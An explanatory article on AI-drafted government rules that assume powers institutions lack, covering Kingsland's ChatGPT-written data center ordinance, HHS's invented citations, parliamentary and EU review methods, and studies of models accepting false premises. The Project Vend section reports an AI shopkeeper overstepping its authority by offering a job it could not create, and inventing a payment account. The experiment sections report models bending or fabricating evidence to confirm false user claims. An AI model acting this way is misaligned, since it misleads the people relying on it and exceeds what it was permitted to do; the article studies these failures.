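Eleven days after the vote, a businessman named Kirk Tovey applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. In April, Spell learned about the missing hearing when he met Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, an environmental group. Later that day, while working on an email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

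The commander of the nearby submarine base asked the city to postpone Tovey's application, citing water supplies and the electricity grid, and Tovey withdrew it on 4 May, according to The Current's *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County* (2026). The missing zone would not have blocked the application, because he was asking for light industrial zoning, which Kingsland has.

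The surrounding county was more explicit about the limits of its powers. It adopted a six-month moratorium on data centers the day after Tovey withdrew. At the meeting, Commissioner Ben Casey pointed out that the moratorium would apply only to land outside the cities, according to The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026). A sentence like his in a draft can keep readers from assuming that a county rule binds a city.

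### Suspended or rescinded?

Accounts differ on what happened to Kingsland's ordinance. In early May the city proposed to suspend it for 90 days, and the council was due to vote on 11 May. Under the draft resolution, staff would also have stopped accepting applications for data centers during the suspension. Raw Story says city leaders "moved to suspend" the rules. Downing, writing in December 2026, says the council later rescinded them.

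Both accounts can be right. A suspension that began on 11 May would have run out on 9 August, and the council could have repealed the ordinance during that time or afterwards. "Suspended" describes what the city proposed in May, and "rescinded" comes from a later report of the outcome. The minutes of the council's meetings would establish the dates and whether the city held a hearing before the repeal. If the ordinance was a zoning ordinance, the repeal was also a zoning decision under the code's definition.

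### Fees that the water superintendent disputed

Kingsland's ordinance on backflow, the flow of water from a customer's pipes back into the public supply, came about in a similar way. ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees, then to write a guide for staff. Spell answered "yes" each time, and the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later, Raw Story reports.

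The package included a registration fee of $25 a year, which the city's water superintendent told Hsieh should have been a one-time charge. The superintendent also did not recognise another of the water fees, according to Downing.

These fees probably do not count as assumed powers. Nothing in the reports suggests that Kingsland lacked the authority to charge them, and a council may choose to make a fee annual. But nobody seems to have made that choice. A chatbot proposed an amount and a frequency, which became law although the official responsible for the water system had not decided on them. The fee he did not recognise is closer to a gap in capacity, because if the water department does not know about a charge, probably nobody is collecting it.

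The superintendent noticed the errors because he knew how the system worked. An easy way to review a plan is to show each step to the person who would have to carry it out. In Kingsland, this check seems to have happened only when a reporter called.

### Invented studies in government documents

AI errors in government more often make the news when a document cites research that does not exist. The clearest recent example is a lawsuit over grants from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress had funded a range of approaches, including education about contraceptives. HHS rewrote the criteria to favour programmes about abstinence and "body literacy". Several counties, a sex education nonprofit and a branch of Planned Parenthood sued in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. US Department of Health and Human Services*.

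Around the start of September 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper of the federal district court in Washington put the changes on hold while the case continues. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reproduces passages about his opinion. He found that the department's calls for applications cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support its claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Of seven cited articles, two appeared to be wholly invented and three were missing from the journals that had supposedly published them.

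Techdirt's headline overstates the ruling. The judge inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors, and he halted the change to the grants. He called that change "likely arbitrary and capricious", the phrase American courts use when an agency has not given adequate reasons for its action.

HHS had already had similar trouble in May 2025, when its report on Americans' health, known as the MAHA report, included references that readers could not find. Many suspected that AI had been used. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or semi-official documents.

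Anyone can look up a cited study by name, as they can a court case, to find out whether it was invented. Five of the seven articles in the HHS documents failed this check. Checking whether a real article supports a claim takes longer because someone has to read it.

The same method would not have caught the problem in Kingsland's ordinance. "Heavy industrial" is not a reference, so someone checking the ordinance's sources would have had no reason to look it up. Someone who searched for the phrase anyway would have found many real heavy industrial zones in other cities and might have been reassured. A reader could find the problem only by comparing the ordinance with Kingsland's own code, and nothing in the ordinance would prompt that comparison.

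The HHS case also involves a dispute about powers. The plaintiffs argued that the executive branch may not rewrite the conditions that Congress attached to the money. They could still have argued this if HHS had cited seven genuine articles that each said what the department claimed, although that would have removed the most embarrassing part of the case. To judge the argument, a court has to read the law that provides the money. Correcting the bibliography would not give HHS any missing authority, and it might make a document with a more serious fault look more trustworthy.

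### An AI shopkeeper

ChatGPT's draft could affect the public only through Spell and the council. People have less chance to intervene when a model works as an *agent*, meaning it acts through tools instead of only writing text for someone else to use. An agent can also be wrong about its own abilities and authority.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two reports in 2025 on Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, helped run the experiment. In the first phase, which lasted about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices and exchanged messages with customers under the name Claudius. It was told in its instructions that it was a digital agent and that people from Andon Labs could do physical work for it, such as restocking, for an hourly fee.

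On 1 April 2025 Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes or make a delivery. Shortly before, Claudius had claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the family in *The Simpsons*, to sign a contract. The claimed visit is a factual hallucination, but the promised delivery is a step in a plan, and it fails because Claudius has no body with which to carry it out.

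During the same phase, Claudius for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Step 2 of the Northport plan similarly relies on an ombudsman who does not exist, but a customer who tried to pay Claudius would find out almost at once that the account was not real.

The second report, from December 2025, covers newer models and includes a clearer case of missing authority. After hearing about thefts from the shop, Claudius tried to hire a member of staff as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum. Claudius could send the offer, just as Northport's health department can post a letter headed "Order", but sending it did not create a job, and offering a legal wage would not have changed that.

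Giving the model the local law would probably help prevent errors like Kingsland's, but a reviewer would still have to check that the model used it. The prompt that Hsieh quotes asks ChatGPT to adapt DeKalb's rules and does not mention Kingsland's code. ChatGPT might have avoided the phrase "heavy industrial" if Spell had also pasted in Kingsland's list of districts. But Claudius had the relevant fact in its instructions and still promised a delivery that contradicted it.

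Anthropic could not fully explain the episode, and the shop is an unusual setting to generalise from because customers amused themselves by testing the shopkeeper. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also dates from early 2025, so experiments are needed to measure how often newer agents overstate what they can do.

### How far case reports reach

Kingsland's ordinance went from a chatbot through a city manager to a council vote with a reference to a zone that the city's code does not list, which anyone can confirm by comparing the two texts. This one case is enough to prove that such faults occur. It also shows that human review, at least of the kind Kingsland had, does not reliably catch them.

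The cases also show how problems came to light. An environmental campaigner raised the missing hearing, a superintendent questioned the fees after the city had approved them, and customers challenged the promise of in-person delivery. These people had practical knowledge of the matter or a stake in the result. In Kingsland, the normal approval process had ended before anyone objected. City staff re-examined how the ordinance fitted the zoning rules in the spring, but only after Tovey's application had made data centers controversial locally.

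These cases don't show how often AI-written plans assume powers that institutions lack. Hsieh filed more than 150 requests and got one complete history, from an official willing to hand over everything. Officials who refused might have worse records than Spell's, or they might have better legal advice. Even for Kingsland, the reports describe only a few striking documents, and nobody has published a count of the city's AI-drafted ordinances that are free of such faults. Someone could produce that count for this one city by checking every ordinance in the transcripts against the code.

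The cases that reach the press are also a skewed sample. Journalists look hardest at laws that people are already fighting over, so a data center next to a submarine base attracts more scrutiny than a staff policy on discrimination. A faulty clause may sit unnoticed in a city's code for years if nobody tries to use it. Invented studies are easier to find than missing powers, so they are likely to be over-represented in any collection of AI errors in government.

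A single case also cannot show that AI made the fault more likely. Local governments were adopting rules of doubtful legality long before chatbots. GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers due to legal issues* (2025) reports that Jones County, also in Georgia, rescinded a set of data center ordinances in November 2025, seven weeks after passing them, over concerns that it might not have passed them legally. Hill County in Texas dropped a one-year moratorium on data centers the month after approving it. According to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026), a developer that had spent nearly $1 million on its project had sued, arguing that the county had no legal authority to impose the ban. The county said it dropped the moratorium to protect taxpayers from the cost of losing, which left the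 question of its authority unanswered.

The complaints in those two counties concerned doubtful procedure and doubtful authority, and any drafter can give grounds for such complaints, with or without a chatbot. To find out whether chatbots make these problems more common, researchers would need reviewers to compare AI-drafted and human-drafted ordinances from similar places without knowing which were which.

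## How reviewers find missing powers, and what they report about AI drafts

In Kingsland, nobody seems to have compared the draft ordinance with the city's code before the vote. Finance ministries, courts and scholars of public administration have developed methods for such comparisons, most of them decades before chatbots. These methods should also work on machine-written text, though nobody designed them for it.

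### Five questions about each step

A reviewer can turn the four-part condition for a sound step into a routine. For each step of the plan:

1. Write down who acts and exactly what they do.
2. Find the enabling provision that gives this body this power.
3. Read the provision for conditions, such as a notice, a hearing or a consent, and check that the plan meets them before the step begins.
4. Work out how much staff time, money and data the step needs, and compare that with what the body has.
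5. List everyone else who has to agree, and ask what happens if one of them refuses.

The first question can expose a fault by itself. A sentence such as "unsafe boilers will be replaced within a year" has no actor, and a reviewer who tries to supply one may find no one who could do the work. The fifth question only partly overlaps with the third, because some agreements are legal conditions but many are not. A trade union or a software supplier, for example, may have no formal say over a policy and still be able to delay it for a year.

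In step 3 of the Northport plan, the health department matches addresses against the state benefits register. This requires at least two acts, because the state agency that keeps the register has to hand over records before the department can compare them with its own list of rented homes. The plan names only the department, so the reviewer adds the agency as a second actor.

The agency needs an enabling provision to disclose the records, and the department needs a separate one to use them. In Northport, both disclosure and use depend on the state's consent, which the city does not have, so the step fails at the third question.

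It is worth carrying on anyway, because nobody has yet checked capacity. Suppose software can match nine in ten of the 12,000 addresses, and a clerk needs ten minutes to settle each of the others by hand:

1,200 addresses × 10 minutes = 12,000 minutes = 200 hours

That is five weeks' work for one clerk, which the department can probably manage if it knows in advance. For the fifth question, the reviewer might add the contractor that runs the department's database to the list of people who must cooperate. In a short note, the reviewer could then ask the drafter to add an earlier step in which the department applies to the state for access, to allow five weeks of a clerk's time, and to explain how the department will choose homes if the state refuses.

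### The British accounting officer

Every department and agency in British central government has an *accounting officer*, usually its most senior official, who is responsible for most of these questions. Parliament holds this person to account for how the body uses public money, and HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025) requires them to make sure that spending meets four standards.

| Standard | What the proposal needs |
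|---|---|
| Regularity | A sufficient legal basis, Parliament's authority, the Treasury's authorisation and room in the budget |
| Propriety | High standards of public conduct, and respect for Parliament's procedures and expectations |
| Value for money | A better result for the public purse as a whole than the alternatives, including doing nothing |
| Feasibility | Accurate and sustainable implementation, on time and with the resources available |

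Regularity covers the second and third review questions, and feasibility covers the fourth. For regularity, HM Treasury's *Accounting Officer Assessments Guidance* (2023) lists three sources of legal power for a department. The first is specific legislation. The second is the common law, which lets a department do what any reasonable person might do, such as form a company. A department cannot use the common law to get around a statute, for example by paying a grant at a higher rate than the law allows. The third is the prerogative, a limited set of powers used mainly for defence and treaties. If none of these provides the necessary power, the department needs a new Act and may have to bid for time in Parliament.

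A closed list like this helps reviewers of assumed powers, who always have to prove a negative. Someone who has searched all three places with a lawyer's help can reasonably stop. A city could draw up its own list, perhaps consisting of its charter, its ordinances and the state laws on local government.

The legal test requires only a "respectable argument" that the action is lawful. In the hardest cases, the government's Law Officers give a view, which settles the question for the assessment. A proposal can therefore pass even if a court later rules that the institution lacks the power, so when a power is disputed, the test determines who bears that risk.

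A department normally cannot spend anything on delivering a new service that ministers intend to keep until the Act authorising it has received royal assent. With the Treasury's consent, departments can make an exception for initiatives that last no more than two years or cost no more than £2.75 million a year, but they cannot use it to start a permanent service before royal assent. Before setting up a new public body, a department must make sure that the legal powers exist. A plan for a new regulator to issue fines in its first month would break this rule unless Parliament had already legislated.

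Some missed conditions can be fixed afterwards. If a department spends beyond the limit the Treasury has delegated to it, the Treasury can approve the spending later, provided it would have agreed at the time. But where a statute requires the Treasury's consent, going ahead without it is unlawful, and later consent cannot change that. A reviewer who finds an unmet condition should therefore check whether later approval could fix it.

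HM Treasury's guidance on feasibility is looser and gives no formula. Officials should look for precedents, market tests and pilot studies, treat novelty and high error rates as warnings, and check that enough public resources are available and likely to stay available. Someone still has to count the available staff, such as inspectors. When a project involves several public bodies, each accounting officer remains responsible for their own organisation's resources, and the guidance includes a template for recording who does what.

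If a proposal fails a test, the officer first tries to redesign it. If that does not work, the officer asks the minister for a written *direction* to proceed, which the minister can give, citing urgency for example. A direction can settle a dispute about feasibility or value for money, so a minister can order officials to attempt something they think they lack the staff for. But a direction cannot supply a missing legal power or make an unlawful act lawful, and it gives no protection if a court rules against the government.

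Outsiders will find it harder to judge how well the tests work in practice. Since 2017, departments have had to write an assessment of every project in the government's major projects portfolio, and normally publish a summary. Under the guidance, departments should do more than assert that each standard is met, but they leave out sensitive material, including official ratings of how likely a project is to succeed. At a hearing of the Public Accounts Committee (2022), the chair called the assessments "very useful documents" and said the committee had concerns about how some of the process worked.

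The Treasury has since revised the rulebook. HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026) announced new guidance in April 2026 on spending that is new in kind, controversial or likely to raise costs elsewhere in the public sector. The rulebook's 2025 edition already required the Treasury's explicit consent for such spending, however small the sum. An imaginative AI-drafted scheme could easily involve such spending, and its drafter might not think to list the Treasury among those who must agree.

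### A legal basis for every European act

The European Union applies the second review question to itself. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may use only the powers that its member states have given it in the treaties, and all other powers stay with the states. Each EU law therefore opens by citing the treaty article that authorizes it.

In 1987 the EU's Court of Justice annulled two regulations on tariff preferences for developing countries because the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had cited only "the Treaty" without saying which article. The EU had the power to set tariffs, but the Council still had to identify the article it was using because different articles can require different voting rules.

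A later case shows that a citation is not enough either. In 1998 the EU adopted a directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising, citing a treaty article on the single market. Germany challenged the directive, and the court annulled it in 2000. The article was real and properly cited, but it gave the EU power to remove obstacles to trade and distortions of competition, and the court could not see how banning tobacco advertising on café ashtrays and parasols did either. The treaty also ruled out harmonising national laws to protect public health. In 2003 the EU adopted a narrower ban covering newspapers, radio and the internet, which the court upheld when Germany challenged it again.

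A reviewer who only confirmed that the cited article existed would have passed the 1998 directive. To find the fault, the reviewer had to read the article and compare it with the directive. The legal-basis rule covers only part of a review, since a law can rest on a valid treaty article and still give national authorities work they have no staff to do.

### Starting from the far end

*Backward Mapping*, an article by the policy scholar Richard Elmore from the winter of 1979–80, proposes that planners start with the behaviour at the lowest level that creates the need for a policy. They then move up one organisation at a time, asking what each can do to affect that behaviour and what resources it would need. Planners usually work in the opposite direction, from what the legislature or minister intends down through the agencies to the public. Elmore called this forward mapping and thought it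 encouraged a false belief that the people at the top control everything below them.

If a city's sewers keep blocking because restaurants pour cooking fat down the drain, a forward plan might start with a council resolution and end with inspectors fining owners. A backward plan starts with a kitchen worker holding a pan of hot fat at midnight, and works back to what would make that person pour it into a drum. The worker would probably do so if there were a drum by the back door and a lorry emptied it every week, so the city may need a contract with a waste firm more than it needs a power to fine.

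Elmore's method can remove a missing power from a plan by showing that nobody needs it. It is also good at exposing weak capacity, because the reviewer considers the inspector and the kitchen worker before the council. It is weaker on law because its two questions concern ability and resources. A reviewer has to add a third about legal authority at each level.

Assumption-based planning is a method for finding the assumptions a plan depends on. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed it for the US Army and published it in 1993. In Dewar's later terms, an assumption is *load-bearing* if its failure would force significant changes to the plan, and *vulnerable* if plausible events within the plan's lifetime would make it fail. Planners list the assumptions, including unwritten ones, and pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. For these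 they choose *signposts* (early signs of trouble), *shaping actions* to keep the assumption true, and *hedging actions* in case it fails.

Suppose the city with the blocked sewers assumes that the county's treatment works will take the fat it collects. The assumption is load-bearing because the city would have nowhere to send the fat if the county stopped taking it. A signpost might be the date when the county next reviews what the works accepts. A five-year agreement with the county would be a shaping action, and an option to sell the fat to a biodiesel firm would be a hedge.

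Much of this method is designed for assumptions that are true now but might stop being true. When a plan assumes a power that an institution doesn't have, the assumption is false from the start, so there is no point in watching for signs that it is about to fail. Reviewers can still use the first half of the method, which is the search for what the plan depends on without saying so. The second half suits proposed powers, which somebody may refuse to grant.

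### Seventy agreements in Oakland

*Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, is the classic study for the fifth review question. It follows a federal project to create jobs in Oakland, California, mainly for unemployed members of minority groups. The Economic Development Administration, a federal agency, announced about $23 million for the project in 1966. The project had money and broad support, but several years later it had produced few of the jobs. Pressman and Wildavsky identified 30 points at which somebody had to make a decision before the project could continue. Many of these decisions required several parties to agree, so they counted 70 agreements.

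If each agreement has the same probability *p*, and each is independent of the others, the probability of getting all 70 is *p* multiplied by itself 70 times:

0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 0.03

0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49

If each agreement is 95% likely, the whole project has about a 3% chance, and the odds fall below even at the fourteenth agreement. At 99%, the project has about a 49% chance. The odds are this low even though nobody in the model is hostile.

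The usual objection is that agreements are neither independent nor final. People who have approved the first three stages of a project tend to approve the fourth, and one mayor may control ten of the decisions. In the extreme case, all the parties agree or refuse together for the same reason, so if each has a 95% chance of agreeing, the project also has a 95% chance of success. Planners can also come back after a refusal. If each party gets a second chance at the same 95%, the probability of each agreement rises to 99.75%, and the probability of getting all 70 rises to about 84%. Elinor Bowen worked through this sort of correction in a 1982 article and also considered bundling decisions together. Ten bundles at 95% each give about a 60% chance of success.

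The corrected figures are no better as forecasts, since nobody knows the true probabilities and second attempts take time. The list of agreements is more useful to a reviewer than the percentage. But the formula shows how a missing power differs from a reluctant partner. If one of the 70 agreements has to come from a body with no power to give it, the chance of getting that agreement is zero however often the body is asked, so the whole plan's chance of success is also zero.

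### What the House's drafting lawyers report

Nonpartisan lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel, who turn members' ideas into bills, review many of the AI drafts in Congress. In a Politico article by Owen Dahlkamp, one anonymous person says these lawyers spend longer fixing such drafts than they would spend writing from scratch. The Next Web reports that Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. It describes the anonymous person as a technology adviser to the office, while Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* calls the person a congressional staffer.

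Politico's sources named three kinds of error. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said AI struggles to tell whether money should be a tax credit, deduction or exclusion, or a grant. Another person said definitions can cause problems, because a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, warned of incorrect references to existing statutes.

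Each of these mistakes can lead to an assumed power, though none is exactly one itself. Tax authorities administer a tax credit, whereas a grant requires an agency to award it and money to hand out, so the wrong choice can leave a programme with nobody to run it. A faulty definition can exclude a government from a role that the rest of the bill requires it to play. If a bill is meant to give an agency a power but amends a section that does not exist, the agency may end up without that power.

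The office's Comparative Print Suite helps with the last of these. The software shows how a bill would change existing law, and returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. That error can expose a reference to a missing section, but not a bill that relies on a power without citing anything.

Reviewers also need to be able to ask what a draft was meant to do. Staff who use AI no longer have to learn an issue as deeply, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes an earlier process for tax bills, in which Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned staff about their policy choices and the alternatives before anybody wrote statutory text. The House's tax committee began to require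 text before its drafting sessions in the mid-1990s, so that practice was declining long before chatbots. The post also raises the hopeful possibility that drafters could use AI repeatedly within such a conversation instead of replacing the conversation with it.

### Staffing and the two growth figures

Warren Burke, who heads the office, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that it had 73 attorneys, up from 47 in 2018, but that their average experience had fallen from 15.5 years to 12.1 (*Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, 2025). The Next Web reports that when he testified in March 2026, the office had 78 attorneys, 58% of whom had served for less than ten years. New recruits do not help immediately, because the experts who draft in a field also have to train newcomers.

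In the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments. Divided among the 68 attorneys it had in the second year, that is about 760 documents each, or roughly three every two working days. That leaves little time to look for a provision that a draft doesn't mention.

Burke also described a new "formatting only" track, in which the office formats clients' own text without legal review. This frees lawyers for the requests that need them, but an AI draft could also pass through the office without a lawyer checking its legal content. Nothing in the testimony indicates that this has happened.

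Two very different growth figures are in circulation:

| Requests to the office | 118th Congress | 119th Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |
| Day 61 to month 13 | 18,708 | 17,616 | −5.8% |

The first row comes from Burke's 2025 testimony and the second from his 2026 testimony. The third is the difference between them, which assumes that both testimonies count requests the same way. If they do, the office received slightly fewer requests after the first 60 days than in the previous Congress. The early surge seems to reflect members asking sooner more than a lasting increase. Gizmodo gives 72% as the rise for 2025 without saying that it covers only the first 60 days.

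Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Burke did not attribute the 72% to AI, and the number of bills introduced had been rising for years. It rose from 6,536 in the 114th Congress to 9,709 in the 117th, which ended weeks after ChatGPT's release, and then to 10,564 in the 118th. A flat count of requests would not rule out an effect either, because AI could make each request slower to handle. In March 2026 Burke wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". He added that text from outside, whether produced by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise.

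Eight knowledgeable interviewees can establish that certain errors occur, and their examples are specific enough to help anyone checking a draft. But their interviews cannot show how common the errors are, how many hours they take to fix, or whether AI drafts are worse than those that lobbyists and inexperienced staff have always sent in. People remember infuriating drafts better than adequate ones, and may not notice AI in the good ones, since one staffer said that users tend not to talk about it. The office could learn much more by recording, for a few months, where each draft came from and how long it took to fix.

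### Lawyers on AI-written federal rules

Courts hold federal agencies to a stricter standard than Congress, and can strike down a rule that the agency had no statutory authority to make or did not adequately explain. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, sees both dangers in the Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026), he criticises the department's general counsel for wanting rules that are merely "good enough". He also argues that an agency may break the law by rubber-stamping a model's output, even if the rule itself is sound, because the law requires the agency to consider the evidence and respond to public comments. He calls these arguments reasonable but untested.

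Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*. ChatGPT, asked about the national air quality standard for ozone, recommended lowering it from 70 parts per billion to 60. The Environmental Protection Agency has the power to set that standard, but it could not lawfully do so on ChatGPT's recommendation alone, because it must consult an advisory committee, examine the health evidence and weigh the alternatives. The recommendation therefore passes the second review question and fails the third.

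Coglianese describes a project at the Department of Veterans Affairs that is a closer example of an assumed capacity. Staff of DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, used a language model to find contracts that did not directly support patient care. They considered these contracts for cancellation because they assumed that hospitals either did not need the services or could have their own staff take them over. The contracts given to the model did not show whether the hospitals had staff to spare.

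Both lawyers see good uses for language models. Coglianese thinks they can help sort public comments and do other routine work that junior staff do. He also thinks that if an agency had properly validated a tool and it demonstrably outperformed people, deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be unlawful. Ascher, in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), would let models survey the legal literature, draft arguments against a proposal and improve its prose, with staff reviewing the results as they would a junior colleague's work. He thinks reviewers should also see the prompts, and that agencies should generate no more text than their staff have time to check.

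His most useful rule for this subject is that agencies should not rely on a model where checking its answer would take as much work as doing the task. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision far more easily than a claim that it fits every relevant decision. Likewise, "the department has the authority it needs" is hard to check, whereas "section 12 gives the department this authority" takes a few minutes with the housing code. An agency can therefore make review easier by requiring a model to cite an enabling provision for every step. The model may invent a provision, but a search of the code will reveal that.

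Whether models could do some of the checking depends on Coglianese's distinction between one-off decisions and repeated tasks. Nobody can validate a model's advice on the ozone standard by its track record, because the agency sets only one such standard. But reviewers look for missing powers in many drafts, and lawyers can often agree on the answers, so researchers can measure how often a model gets them right.

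## Experiments: do models challenge false assumptions in a request?

A user's request can itself assume a power that an institution does not have. Suppose a Northport official asks a chatbot, "How should the tenants' ombudsman set fines for cold homes?" The question presupposes that the city has an ombudsman and that the ombudsman can fine people. If the chatbot replies with a scale of fines, it has accepted both assumptions, and any plan based on the reply will have the same fault as step 2.

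Researchers have tested many models on questions that contain false assumptions. The questions are about history, medicine or court cases rather than the powers of public bodies, so the evidence is indirect for AI-written plans.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of a user who asks why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. She was in the majority. A model that invents a reason fails their test. A model that declines to discuss the case also fails, because the user would still believe she dissented. A good answer corrects the premise and names the justices who did dissent. By that standard, the chatbot should tell the official that Northport has no tenants' ombudsman.

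### How the wording of a request changes the answer

For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, most of them clearly true or clearly false. They put each claim to the models at five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming it. The table applies these five levels to Northport. Its percentages come from their experiment and show the share of false claims that three of the models contradicted.

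| Wording | Northport equivalent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Can Northport's tenants' ombudsman fine landlords? | 84% | 79% | 79% |
| Mild presupposition | I've heard that the ombudsman can fine landlords. Can you tell me more? | 79% | 71% | 69% |
| Firm presupposition | Everyone accepts that the ombudsman can fine landlords. What is the evidence? | 76% | 67% | 63% |
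| Writing request | Good sources say the ombudsman can fine landlords. Could you help me write an article confirming it? | 70% | 61% | 50% |
| Writing demand | Write a full report confirming that the ombudsman can fine landlords. | 59% | 63% | 30% |

All three were used here as *reasoning* models, meaning they wrote out some working before they answered. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested six 2025 models both with reasoning and with little or none. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still left 26 to 42% of false claims unchallenged.

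That range slightly understates the problem because it averages over all five wordings, including a neutral question that presupposes nothing. Without the neutral question, the range is about 29 to 47%. With the strongest wording, it is 37 to 70%.

Firmer wording also made most models more accurate about true claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 80% of them when the question was neutral and 91% when the user demanded a report. Firmer wording therefore seems to make models more likely to agree, whether or not the claim is true.

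Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57%, the model expressed some doubt in its reasoning but still supported the claim. In 43%, the model selected or misrepresented evidence to suit the claim. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always after the user had asked for a piece of writing.

Officials who want a plan are asking for a piece of writing, so the bottom two rows are probably the best guide to what they will get. But the user in the experiment told the model to confirm the claim, and a request like "draft a scale of fines for the ombudsman" doesn't pressure it that way. On the other hand, that request isn't about whether the ombudsman exists, so a model may be less likely to check. The experiment doesn't show which difference matters more.

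The result does suggest an easy precaution, which is to ask the neutral question in a separate conversation before asking for the draft. This won't catch every false claim, since the reasoning models missed 15 to 22% of them even when asked neutrally.

Models also differ widely. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports testing a small on-device model on 110 questions with false premises. Some asked about a property of something that does not exist, much like a question about Northport's ombudsman. The model invented an answer to 69% of the questions. Three comparable small models did so 43 to 62 percentage points less often, so a model does not have to be large to avoid most of these errors. The first model refused under 1% of ordinary questions, so it was not obviously giving up caution to be more helpful.

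### When the false claim comes from a document

An official may also paste in a document, as Kingsland's city manager did with DeKalb County's rules. If a consultant's report refers to "the tenants' ombudsman", the false assumption appears to have an expert's backing.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, measured the effect of such backing. They asked eight models trivia questions, then asked again with a note that began "According to the verified source" and gave a wrong answer. Seven of the models switched to the note's answer on 45 to 88% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so on 0.6%. In the five models tested with different wordings, a tentative note changed the fewest answers and a "verified" one the most.

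In four of the eight models, the same wrong answer had much less effect when it came from a user claiming to be an expert than when it came from a verified source. For GPT-5.4, the verified source raised the share of wrong answers by about 35 percentage points, while the self-described expert lowered it by 3. For Grok 4.20, the verified source raised it by 80 points and the self-described expert by 1. A test that used only users' own assertions would make these two models seem hard to mislead.

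Kumar and Chopra then searched some of the open models for *directions*, patterns in a model's internal activity that they could remove while it ran. In three models, removing the direction linked to sources cut agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the direction linked to users cut it by at most 11. Training a model to challenge its users may therefore do little to make it challenge a document.

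Kumar and Chopra used trivia questions that the models could already answer correctly, and the notes were labelled as verified. By contrast, a consultant's report would mention the ombudsman in passing, and the model may have no better information to check it against. Making models distrust documents in general would also be a mistake, because the best evidence about Northport's powers is itself a document, the city's code. A useful model would give the code more weight than the consultant's report, but they did not test whether models can rank sources this way.

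### Extracting and checking presuppositions

The usual remedy is a two-stage method. A model first lists what the question presupposes, then checks each item, often against documents that a search has retrieved. If every item passes, the model answers the question. If one fails, it corrects the user. For "How should the tenants' ombudsman set fines?", the list would include:

- Northport has a tenants' ombudsman.
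- The ombudsman has the power to fine.

The method looks well suited to detecting assumed powers because it has the model state the request's unstated assumptions. But Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that catch more false presuppositions also tend to reject more true ones. They compared several methods on four sets of questions, using small open models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini also scored every response, including its own, from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of Gemini's responses to cancer questions, written without outside documents, that earned the top score.

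| Method | Question with a false presupposition | Sound question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% |
| Extract and check | 57% | 63% |
| First ask whether the question assumes anything false | 92% | 5% |
| Use a prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% |

With the third method, the model objects to almost all sound questions, so the method is nearly useless on them. Testing it only on faulty questions hides this problem and makes the method look excellent.

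To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave the checking stage a correct list of presuppositions, so that errors in the first stage could not affect the result. On the cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 93 of 100 false presuppositions as false, but it also labelled 78 of 116 true ones (67%) as false. A false presupposition was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely as a true one to be labelled false. A small model trained for medicine did no better.

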